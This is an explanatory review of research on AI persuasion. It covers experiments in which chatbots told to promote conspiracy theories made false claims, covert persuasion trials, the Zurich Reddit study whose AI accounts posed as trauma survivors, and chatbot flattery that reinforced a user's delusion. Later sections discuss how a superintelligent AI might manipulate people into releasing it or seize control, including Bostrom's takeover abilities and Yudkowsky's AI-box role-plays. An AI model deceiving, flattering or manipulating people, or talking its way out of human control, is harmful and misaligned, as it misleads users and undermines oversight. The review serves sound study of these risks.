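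The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safety training. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which complied with the instruction to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. Belief rose by 11.9 points when this model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The sizes of the two effects did not differ significantly in either experiment, so truth had no clear advantage on average. There was no control group, but Costello and colleagues cite earlier work in which a chat on another subject barely changed such beliefs.

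Arguing for the truth produced large changes more often than arguing against it. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

Participants in those two experiments rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger than the honest one's and said it gave them more new information. They rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased. An analysis of all four experiments reports better ratings for the honest chatbot, so it isn't clear which one people generally prefer. Neither result suggests that people could reliably tell when a chatbot was misleading them.

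The damage was easy to undo. The researchers told the misled participants that the model had deceived them, and a second conversation with an AI corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, to below where it had started. But these participants learned of the deception and received the correction immediately, while people misled by a chatbot outside an experiment may never learn that it deceived them.

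In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its claims that were false when it argued for a conspiracy fell to 5.9%, from 22.8% in the second experiment. Belief now rose by only 4.6 points, while the case against a theory still lowered it by 11.0. Part of the change came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not promote the theory as instructed, which lowered belief by 14.4 points. If x is the average change in the other 85%, then

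0.852 × x − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.55,

which gives an x of about 7.8 points. An AI can therefore still mislead people with mostly true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

The fourth experiment tested four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote a conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
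|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 points |

People's belief in the theory rose substantially with Grok and Gemini, although most of the claims were false. GPT-5.2 usually argued against it despite its instructions, so developers can apparently build models that are hard to use in this way.

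People were more careful about what they would say in public. The share willing to post in favour of a theory on social media fell by 23.9 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by at most 8.8 points, which was not statistically significant, after they heard the case for it. The posts were hypothetical, but the result suggests that a false belief from a chatbot may not spread as easily as a correction.

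All the participants started out unsure, so these experiments don't show whether AI could convert firm sceptics. People who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, while frequent AI users were more resistant. Age and politics made no clear difference.

Hackenburg and colleagues' contest tested more directly whether listeners notice falsehoods, by asking them after each conversation to rate whether their partner had "lied or made things up". This rating had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in suspicion. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. For lies told by people, Hartwig and Bond found a correlation of 0.21, but the two correlations are only roughly comparable because theirs concerns single statements rather than whole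 conversations. Errors in the automated fact-checking would also make listeners look less perceptive than they were. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that people notice when a claim is false.

### Whether it helps to know that the speaker is an AI

Many proposed laws would require labels on AI-generated messages. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues in *PNAS Nexus*. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average, and labeling them did not significantly change the size of that shift, although 92% of participants said they believed the label.

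The AI label described the author as an expert model trained in US policy, which is more flattering than a plain "AI-generated". The researchers also chose issues that were not very divisive and collected the data in 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since then. A blunter label might have some effect, but a label that only identifies who wrote a message doesn't show readers which of the message's claims are false.

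People may even be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. They believed they were talking either to a chatbot or to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. People argued back less and were persuaded more when they thought they were talking to a chatbot. Many saw little point in trying to change an AI's position because they thought it was fixed.

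This does not necessarily conflict with the experiment on labels, because people can't argue back to a written message. However, most people care little about exercise times, and they might argue harder about something that matters to them. Resistance may also be weak because, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, an AI's long, rapid replies give listeners less chance to think of objections.

### What carries over from human liars

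In a text conversation, people can't see a chatbot's face or posture or hear its voice, but these cues reveal little about lying even in a person. The loss of signs of effort may matter more. Some interview methods work by making a lie harder to keep up, but a language model can invent a detailed answer to an unexpected question in seconds. Believing detailed statements helps people judge one another's stories, but it could make a talkative chatbot seem more honest than it is.

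People also tend to believe chatbots by default, which serves them well when the chatbot is mostly accurate. But the share of false claims depends on instructions that the listener usually can't see. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 4.5% of GPT-4o's claims were false when it argued against conspiracy theories, and 22.8% were false when it argued for them. A good experience with a model is therefore weak evidence of how accurate it will be for a different operator. Motives are also hard to judge, because the person with something to gain may be the operator, who doesn't appear in the conversation.

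People can check an AI persuader's claims more easily than a stranger's story, because the claims are mostly about public matters and the written conversation gives them an exact record. They can look the claims up, or ask another chatbot or the same one in a new conversation. In the second experiment, GPT-4o rebutted its own false claims. These checks don't help when an AI poses as a lonely stranger and talks about itself.

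Checking also takes time. The unrestricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' contest made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A listener who spent two minutes on each would need about 74 minutes to check them all, while the conversation itself typically lasted 14 minutes. Checking only the few claims that matter most is more practical.

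## What happens to AI persuasion outside experiments

Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to sit through a conversation. Outside experiments, people have to choose to listen to a chatbot, and most may drop out before they hear its argument. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

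### A chatbot that argued in passing

The best test of this so far is the field experiment that Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For four weeks participants did paid tasks with the chatbot, such as planning trips, and came to trust it slightly more. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for the next eight weeks:

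- 1,422 used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions;
- 1,106 used the ordinary chatbot;
- 632 used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The secret instructions told the chatbot to add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation, when the user was already discussing something like jobs, taxes or poverty. Velez and colleagues chose this issue because few voters have firm views on it and everyday questions about money and work provide openings to mention it.

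Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0.000 to 0.069), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36 (interval 0.31 to 0.41). On whether to pay every adult citizen $1,500 a month, covert argument raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by about 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

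The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. The researchers paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, but the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then added some suggested questions about money and an economic news story to the platform, which brought the share to 60% by the end.

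But a lack of opportunities to persuade explains only part of the result. The covert instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only these additional people, the average effect on them was about 0.034/0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier chats offered the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats offered the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

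The arguments may have been too brief. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open conversation. The arguments' effect may also have faded by the final survey. It was about 0.10 among people who had an opening for the topic in the day before that survey, though the researchers had not planned this comparison. They measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward, and cancelled a later survey that would have shown how long it lasted.

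Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly told the chatbot to present social media favourably to some participants and even-handedly to others. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Covert persuasion can therefore work better when people are already discussing the subject.

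A company that pushed harder would risk exposure. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and this quickly became news. Even with the restrained chatbot, the people it tried to persuade found it slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Both differences were about 0.1 standard deviations, but they sent about as many messages as everyone else.

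The experiment tested brief remarks on one issue, from a chatbot that people had known for a few weeks. It doesn't show what a company could achieve by training a model to persuade, or by having it argue openly with its existing users. It also doesn't show how much influence a chatbot would have over someone who saw it as a friend or partner.

### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Some campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. One candidate who used them, the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, called himself "personally pretty against AI". Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that a person almost always writes the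 first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

Few voters respond to campaign chatbots. According to CBS News, cited by Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbot. A political group that supported Chris Taylor in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election earlier that year told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, or about 0.9%.

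Companies that sell the technology sometimes give higher figures. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Both statements could be true if the company texts each person several times.

As an illustration, suppose that a chatbot moves everyone who replies by 14 points on a 100-point scale, about the average effect of AI in the contest with debaters. If 1.7% of people reply, the average change among everyone contacted is

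0.017 × 14 ≈ 0.24 points.

Even this may be too high, because many replies don't lead to a real conversation. Santalucia said 10–20% of those who engage exchange ten or more texts. If 15% of those who replied moved by the full 14 points and the rest didn't move at all, the average change would be about 0.04 points.

Texts may be more useful for getting supporters to vote. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports that ordinary campaign texts raised turnout in the 2018 midterms by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people.

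### Why election results can't isolate AI's effect

Tadepalli argues that the midterm results are evidence against powerful AI persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending. If those advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

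This makes a very large effect less likely, but it can't rule out a modest one. We don't know how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and any poll taken after people saw an advertisement would already include its effect. An AI-generated advertisement can't answer a voter's objections, so its failure is weak evidence about chatbots.

KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Taylor, whose supporters used the chatbot, won the Wisconsin race by a large margin. But even if each of the 10,000 conversations had been as effective as the open conversation about basic income, they would have produced only about 2,100 extra supporters.

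A campaign could measure the effect properly by texting a random half of its list and surveying people in both halves. But if ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, it would need to survey about 170,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 points. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would reduce that number. Campaigns also have reasons to keep their methods secret, and *AI and the Future of American Politics* suggests that the most important uses of AI in the midterms may not become known until 2027 or later.

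### The cost of a persuaded voter

Reaching people costs money, so a campaign also needs to know whether a chatbot is cheaper than its other methods. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) first ran two experiments with 10,417 people. Chatbots persuaded about as well as videos of human advocates or campaign advertisements. In one experiment, a chatbot and a video each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, an effect that fell to about 5 points after about a month.

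They then estimated what it would cost to produce that lasting effect outside an experiment. For the video, they assumed that a YouTube advertisement costs $50 per thousand views and has only 1% of the effect measured in the experiment, because people pay less attention to it. Each view would then raise support by 0.05 percentage points, so persuading one voter would take 2,000 views, or $100. For the chatbot, they tried three ways of finding people to talk to, and assumed that every conversation had the full 5-point effect.

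| How they found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with an offer of $1 for taking part | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid research participants | $2.39 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper only because Chen and colleagues lowered their estimate of the video's effect but not the chatbot's. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted, and the median was 14%. At 14%, the video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The estimate of the chatbot's effect may also be too high, since people who arrived from Meta's advertisements seemed less persuadable or less willing to engage than the paid participants in the experiments.

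It was also hard to get large numbers of people to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta ad with the $1 offer, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If half of American adults saw the ad and responded at the same rate, the campaign would gain about 57,000 votes. The experiments used Claude 3.5 and 3.7. A more persuasive model would lower the cost per vote, but it would not by itself make more people start a conversation.

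### Influence operations and the Reddit experiment

Governments and hired firms also use AI in covert influence operations, which spread political messages through fake accounts or disguised websites. Tadepalli summarises OpenAI's 2024 report, its first on operations that used its models. None of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its original audience. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because hardly anyone else was replying.

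The report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, so it may miss the most skilful ones. The scale measures reach rather than changes in opinion. AI may also help propagandists by cutting their costs. In 2025 Morgan Wack and colleagues reported that a propaganda website with links to Russia published more than twice as many articles a day after it began using AI. Readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

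AI seems to do much better where people want to hear opposing arguments. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview. In this Reddit forum, people state an opinion, invite others to challenge it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view. Their draft paper reported that the AI comments won deltas three to six times as often as human ones, and that users had not said they suspected AI was writing them.

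The researchers had not asked the forum's users or moderators for permission. Some of their AI accounts pretended to be a trauma counsellor or a rape survivor. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, many users were outraged and the researchers decided not to publish the paper.

These users had not signed up for a study, so the result is evidence that AI can persuade people in an ordinary online setting. But the forum gave the AI an attentive audience, which a campaign would have to pay for. The researchers also did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and many of the human comments may have come later or taken less effort. The false life stories may also have made the AI's comments more persuasive, and a human could have told the same ones.

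### Chatbot users and delusions

The most extreme reports are about people who choose to talk to a chatbot for weeks. In August 2025 *The New York Times* described a Canadian recruiter who spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT. He came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He repeatedly asked whether this was real, and ChatGPT reassured him. He gave up the belief after a different chatbot, Gemini, told him it was almost certainly unfounded.

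Such an outcome can occur without anyone intending it. Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, which can make the models agree too readily. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was too flattering. A chatbot like this may strengthen an idea the user already has, rather than persuade them of one its operator chose.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be around 560,000 of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate is based on conversations rather than diagnoses, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the signs. More than 0.07% of people experience psychosis or mania in any year, so many of these users might have become ill anyway. People may also use a chatbot more because they are already unwell.

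Emotional dependence raises a similar problem. In 2025 researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use.

Chatbots could plausibly worsen some people's delusions, since they are always available and may earn the trust of someone with few people to ask. To show this, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who did not use one, and establish whether heavy use or the symptoms came first.

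### Do experiments overstate the danger?

One of two plausible readings of the field evidence is that experiments overstate the danger because they guarantee the persuader attention that it would otherwise have to win. Velez and colleagues reach this conclusion, citing their own results and Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026. That week, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

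Effects may instead be small only because chatbots' reach and people's trust in them are still growing. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, weighted to represent registered voters. In it, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% who expected to use news articles. But 15% is far more than the 1% or so who answer a campaign's chatbot, and the people who planned to use a chatbot would raise the subject themselves.

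There is less evidence that growing trust will make chatbots more persuasive. In the basic income experiment, covert argument moved people who trusted the chatbot beforehand by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect also showed no clear sign of growing over the eight weeks.

For campaigns and foreign propagandists, the evidence suggests that the main limit on persuasion is getting people's attention, at least for now. It is less reassuring about the companies that run popular chatbots, because they already have that attention. If 50 million voters used the same chatbot and its covert arguments won over 1% of them, that would be 500,000 people. But the true effect could be zero, and voters would probably be harder to persuade on a more divisive issue. Outsiders could also catch the company by regularly asking its chatbot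 the same questions and checking whether the answers had become more political.

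## The arguments over persuasion far beyond the human level

Today's AI ranks above expert persuaders if judged by the experiments, but much lower if judged by the field evidence. Neither kind of evidence can settle how persuasive a much more capable system could be. Elon Musk, whose company makes the chatbot Grok, predicted in an October 2026 post that Tadepalli reproduces that "super persuasive super intelligences" would win over many people in a single attempt, possibly including himself. Others think that no system, however intelligent, could be much more persuasive than skilled people already are.

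### Forethought's estimate of the present level

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an October article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) places AI's persuasive ability between that of the median person and the median professional, such as a salesperson making sales. The higher tiers are the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion, and anything meaningfully better than them. Linch defines persuasion broadly, so the estimate also covers building relationships, mass persuasion and changing what people think others believe.

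Linch accepts that AI beats experts in experiments, but calls the experiments contrived and notes that Hackenburg and colleagues' canvassers were asking for fractions of a pound. If AI persuaded at or above the professional level, Linch would expect far more visible effects. A follow-up, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), adds that people in industries that depend on persuasion use AI about as much as other office workers do, and much less than software engineers do. It places AI between experts and the best humans in the laboratory, but keeps the lower estimate for the real world.

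Experiments may also understate what AI can do. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of r/changemyview, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the Zurich researchers' secret experiment on the forum, it reached about the 98th. The two figures measure different things, and the Zurich accounts used invented life stories, so lying may explain as much of the gap as skill does. Linch replies that harmful AI persuaders would lie too, which makes the Zurich result more realistic.

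Low impact is weaker evidence of low ability than Linch suggests. A champion debater whom nobody invites to speak has little impact, and companies may avoid AI persuaders because they fear embarrassment. But Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include getting people to listen, and AI does seem to lag there. Much of Linch's disagreement with the experimenters is therefore about what counts as persuasion.

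### Social manipulation as a superpower

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world: social manipulation, improving its own intelligence, planning, hacking, developing technology and making money. Social manipulation would help an AI gain supporters and persuade people to release it from their control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that Bostrom calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation.

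His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI's abilities can be very uneven, so it may be excellent at research and poor with people.
2. An AI that is good enough at AI research could use it to build the abilities it lacks, including social ones.
3. A fairly small gain in mental ability gave humans dominance over other animals, so a further gain could bring a similar increase in power.
4. An AI that starts out socially inept could therefore come to outdo all of humanity at manipulation.

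The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the third step. He points out that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. He asks whether a superintelligent computer might compare to us as an elephant compares to a mouse, rather than as a human compares to a mouse.

Bostrom's standard is also relative. If nothing anyone could say would move a particular listener, an AI more persuasive than everyone else would still fail. A superpower in his sense would therefore not necessarily enable an AI to control almost anyone.

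### Combining every persuader's strengths

No salesperson, politician or preacher wins over everyone, but most people are probably susceptible to somebody. An AI that learned all these persuaders' methods and used the right one on each listener would then be more persuasive than any of them. It could also test its replies on simulated listeners before sending them, and would never lose its temper.

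How much this would add depends on whether different methods work on different people. Suppose there are ten styles of persuasion and each works on a tenth of the population. If those tenths are independent of one another, the share of people who are susceptible to at least one style is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If all ten styles work on the same people, the share is still 10%, and combining them adds nothing.

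The evidence so far is closer to the second case. Coppock found that different groups respond to arguments in similar ways, and giving chatbots information about the listener has made them only slightly more persuasive. Sending the most promising of at least 12 drafts made Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots only 0.6 to 2.3 points more persuasive. But these studies tested political messages between strangers, where a preacher's or a con artist's methods may have little chance to work.

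Some of a persuader's strengths also come from who they are rather than the method they use. A voter may listen to a neighbour because they have known each other for twenty years, and an AI can't copy that. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if the best persuader so far had reached the limit of what is possible. AI can therefore probably exceed the best human, but we can't tell from this argument by how much.

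### Offers that people would be right to accept

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to show them, truthfully, that it is in their interest. An AI could find far more actions that benefit both itself and the listener than any human could. Even a completely honest AI could therefore be superhumanly persuasive, and any skill at manipulation would make it more persuasive still.

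Binder compares such a persuader to a market maker, a trader who buys shares from anyone selling, sells them to anyone buying, and keeps the difference in price. His human example is Lyndon Johnson, who led the Democrats in the US Senate in the 1950s. Senators held committee seats largely by seniority, and many had seats they didn't much want. Johnson treated all 203 seats as possible trades, persuaded senators to swap, and gained influence over those who got what they wanted. He did the same with votes, campaign money and local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but still took his deals.

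The number of possible deals grows much faster than the number of people. The Senate then had 96 members, who could form 4,560 pairs and 142,880 groups of three. A million people could form about 500 billion pairs. Only a tiny fraction of these pairs would have anything useful to exchange, but a system that knew what everyone wanted could search for those pairs in a way no person could.

Such deals could do harm even if each one helps the person who accepts it. Suppose each of 1,000 people can make a deal worth 10 units to them, and each deal gives the AI power that reduces everyone's welfare by 0.02 units. Anyone who accepts gains 10 and loses 0.02 from their own deal, so everyone accepts. Each person then gains 10 but loses 20 (1,000 × 0.02) from all the deals combined. Binder thinks competition between AIs might force them to take a smaller share, but also that the smartest one might use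 its early gains to get further ahead.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that people can recognise a good offer. A fraudster's offer can look just as attractive, so a sensible listener may refuse both. Johnson also held a position that let him deliver what he promised, and an AI would first have to obtain one. Because the argument relies on offers that really benefit the listener, it doesn't support the idea that an AI could get people to act against their own interests.

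### A small advantage, many times over

AI might not need to be far more persuasive than people to be dangerous. Rob Wiblin put a general version of this argument, which he credited to Holden Karnofsky, to the economist Bryan Caplan in a 2023 interview for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. On this argument, machines only as capable as competent humans could still overwhelm us, because anyone can copy software. Wiblin suggested that the population of thinking machines was growing by about 100% a year, compared with 1% for people. Caplan replied that machines already greatly outnumber him, which doesn't worry him as long as people design them to serve human ends.

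Having many chatbots helps less with persuasion than it might with other tasks. A thousand chatbots can't all have the same voter's attention, and campaigns already struggle to get enough of it. An AI might do better to concentrate on a few powerful people, such as ministers or the heads of AI companies.

Suppose an AI needs a favour from any one of 100 officials and has an independent 1% chance of persuading each. Its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Doubling its chance with each official to 2% raises this to about 87%. But if three particular officials must all agree, its chance is one in a million at 1% each, and only eight in a million at 2%. Rules that require several people to approve a decision are therefore a strong defence, unless those people all take advice from the same AI.

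Powerful people are used to skilled persuaders and have staff to check what they hear. They may be more vulnerable to a chatbot that they trust and consult every day.

### What a few words can do

Caplan thinks some things are impossible for any persuader. In a 2022 interview, also for 80,000 Hours, he described a bet with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to have wiped out everyone on the earth's surface by 2030. Caplan said that even infinite intelligence could not convince him in ten seconds to kill himself. He argued that the time a persuader would need does not fall to ten seconds as its intelligence increases without limit, and that perhaps no amount of time would be enough. A year later he said that no ten words could convince him either.

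The reasoning is that intelligence only helps a persuader choose among possible messages, so more intelligence doesn't help if none of them would work. Nobody could check every message, since a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ strings of ten words, but it is very plausible that none would work for the act Caplan chose.

Short messages can still have large effects. Most parents would leave a meeting at once if they were told "Your daughter is in hospital", whether or not it was true. The message works because it concerns something they already care about, and it would not make them stop caring. Caplan's example also involves an extreme act and a very short time. It is evidence against the idea that an AI could make anyone do anything, but it is weak evidence about what an AI could achieve with a more modest aim and a year of daily conversations.

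### The limits of a text channel

A persuader who only exchanges text has to learn about the listener from what the listener types. If the listener types 200 words, and each conveys about ten bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), the persuader learns about 2,000 bits. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between its cells, so no ordinary conversation could reveal its exact state, which a persuader would presumably need to know to control a person's every action. A persuader limited to text also lacks most of the conditions that favour manipulation, such as control of the setting.

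People who expect a high ceiling on persuasion sometimes point out that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture can make image-recognition software misidentify it. Similar inputs might exist for the human mind. But researchers find such pictures by examining the software or testing it thousands of times, and the software stays the same between attempts, while a person remembers the last attempt and may walk away. Linch calls such inputs to the mind "cognitive exploits" and says that superhuman persuasion doesn't require them.

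A persuader also may not need to know much about a person. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish more than a million kinds of people, and voice, video and months of use would provide far more information. The limits of text therefore make complete control implausible, but they do not rule out a persuader much better than any human.

Yudkowsky tried to show how persuasive text can be by playing an AI locked in a box. He typed messages to volunteers who played the gatekeeper, and reported that he had talked some of them into letting him out. These role-plays are weak evidence because he did not publish the transcripts, there were few volunteers, and many of them had an unusual interest in the subject. They also knew they were talking to Yudkowsky and that no dangerous AI would escape.

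### A ceiling for rational listeners

In one special case, we can calculate the ceiling. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed a persuader who can't lie but can choose what evidence to collect. In their example, a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict if it reaches 50%. The prosecutor designs an investigation that turns up incriminating evidence against every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of innocent ones. The share of cases with such evidence is

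0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

Half of these defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them. The prosecutor wins 60% of cases, although only 30% of all defendants are guilty and the judge reasons correctly.

No investigation could succeed more often than this. If a listener initially gives a claim probability p and acts only if that probability reaches t, the persuader's chance of success is at most p/t, which in this example is 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If the listener thinks a claim is 1% likely and would act on it at 50%, the chance is at most 2%, however intelligent the persuader is.

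This ceiling applies only to a perfectly rational listener who knows how the persuader chose the evidence. Such a listener would not expect their beliefs to move, on average, in the direction the persuader wanted. Real people's beliefs do move that way, even among voters who knew that a chatbot would try to persuade them. Most people evidently fail to allow for one-sided evidence, so an AI could shift their beliefs further than the formula allows.

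### Noise and skill

Another argument for a low ceiling contrasts persuasion with chess, where fixed rules and clear results let a few players become far better than everyone else. Social life is noisy, and other people react to whatever a persuader does, so extra skill may soon stop helping. Supporters add that famous politicians usually rose to power only once or twice, in circumstances that suited them.

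Random variation between conversations can hide a persuader's skill without making that skill less useful. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contest, AI beat the coached debaters by about 4 points, while the results of single conversations varied by around 20 points. At that level of variation, a listener who talked to the AI would move further than one who talked to a debater only about 56% of the time. Over 1,000 conversations each, the AI's average would almost certainly be higher. The small measured spread between human persuaders is consistent with a low limit on persuasion, but it would also be consistent with a high limit that all people are far below.

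Noise limits persuasion if nobody could predict what will work. Suppose a persuader can foresee and control only 1% of the variance between conversations. The standard deviation of that part is √(0.01 × 20²) = 2 points. The best of 100 approaches would be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so choosing it for each listener would add about 2.5 × 2 = 5 points. If the share is 10%, the gain is about 16 points. The modest gains from choosing among 12 drafts suggest that the share is nearer 1% with present methods, but a better model of listeners might raise it.

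### Evolution and practice

People who could win allies and mates probably had more children, so natural selection has acted on human persuasion for a very long time. There was little selection for skill at advanced mathematics. Persuasion may therefore be one of the last abilities in which AI overtakes people.

But evolution prepared people to talk face to face in small groups, with one brain and one lifetime of experience, not to type 300 words in a second. AI has already overtaken experts in text, so the argument from evolution now applies mainly to speech and long relationships. Evolution also shaped listeners' vigilance, which may work less well against a persuader unlike any human.

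AI systems may also lack practice. A computer can check a mathematical proof in seconds, but finding out whether a message persuaded someone takes a person's time, and the answer is noisy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two versions of a chatbot, a developer would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ≈ 6,300

conversations with each. At $2.39 per conversation, Chen and colleagues' cheapest price, that single comparison would cost about $30,000. Learning what works over months would cost much more. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare chance to check whether AI's progress on tasks with clear answers extends to tasks without them.

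This obstacle is smaller for a company that already has many users. A chatbot with 800 million weekly users would have 12,600 conversations in about ten seconds. Few of these would show whether anyone had changed their mind, but purchases, clicks and approval all provide some feedback, and training on approval has already made some models too flattering. Scarce feedback is therefore a reason to expect slower progress rather than a low limit on AI persuasion. In the follow-up, Linch still thinks AI is reasonably likely to exceed the best humans soon, but now considers it somewhat less likely that this will happen before AI fully automates AI research.

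### What would count against each argument

Some of these arguments concern modest advantages over people and others concern near-total control, so evidence against one may not count against another.

| Argument | Version of the superhuman claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Linch: AI is below the median professional | Better than typical experts | AI brings in more money than professional salespeople or fundraisers in randomised field tests |
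| Bostrom: AI could build its own social skills | Better than all humans combined | AI takes over most AI research but becomes no more persuasive |
| Combining human strengths | Better than the best human | An AI that picks a style for each listener does no better than one that always uses the best single style |
| Binder: mutually beneficial offers | Better than the best human | AI brokers find few deals that people had missed, or people refuse deals that would help them |
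| Many listeners, or a few powerful ones | Better than typical experts is enough | Officials with AI advisers make the same decisions as those without |
| Caplan: no few words could do it | Control of almost anyone | Short messages from a stranger reliably get people to do things they strongly oppose |
| Limits of text | Control of almost anyone | An AI's effect keeps rising steeply as it learns more about the listener |
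| Ceiling for rational listeners | Control of almost anyone | People who know exactly how a persuader selected the evidence move as far as those who don't |
| Noise | Better than the best human, and control | One persuader wins by a wide margin with many different audiences and aims |
| Evolution | Better than the best human | AI beats the most skilled people in speech and over months |
| Scarce feedback | How soon any of these versions comes true | A model trained on users' reactions quickly becomes far more persuasive than other models |
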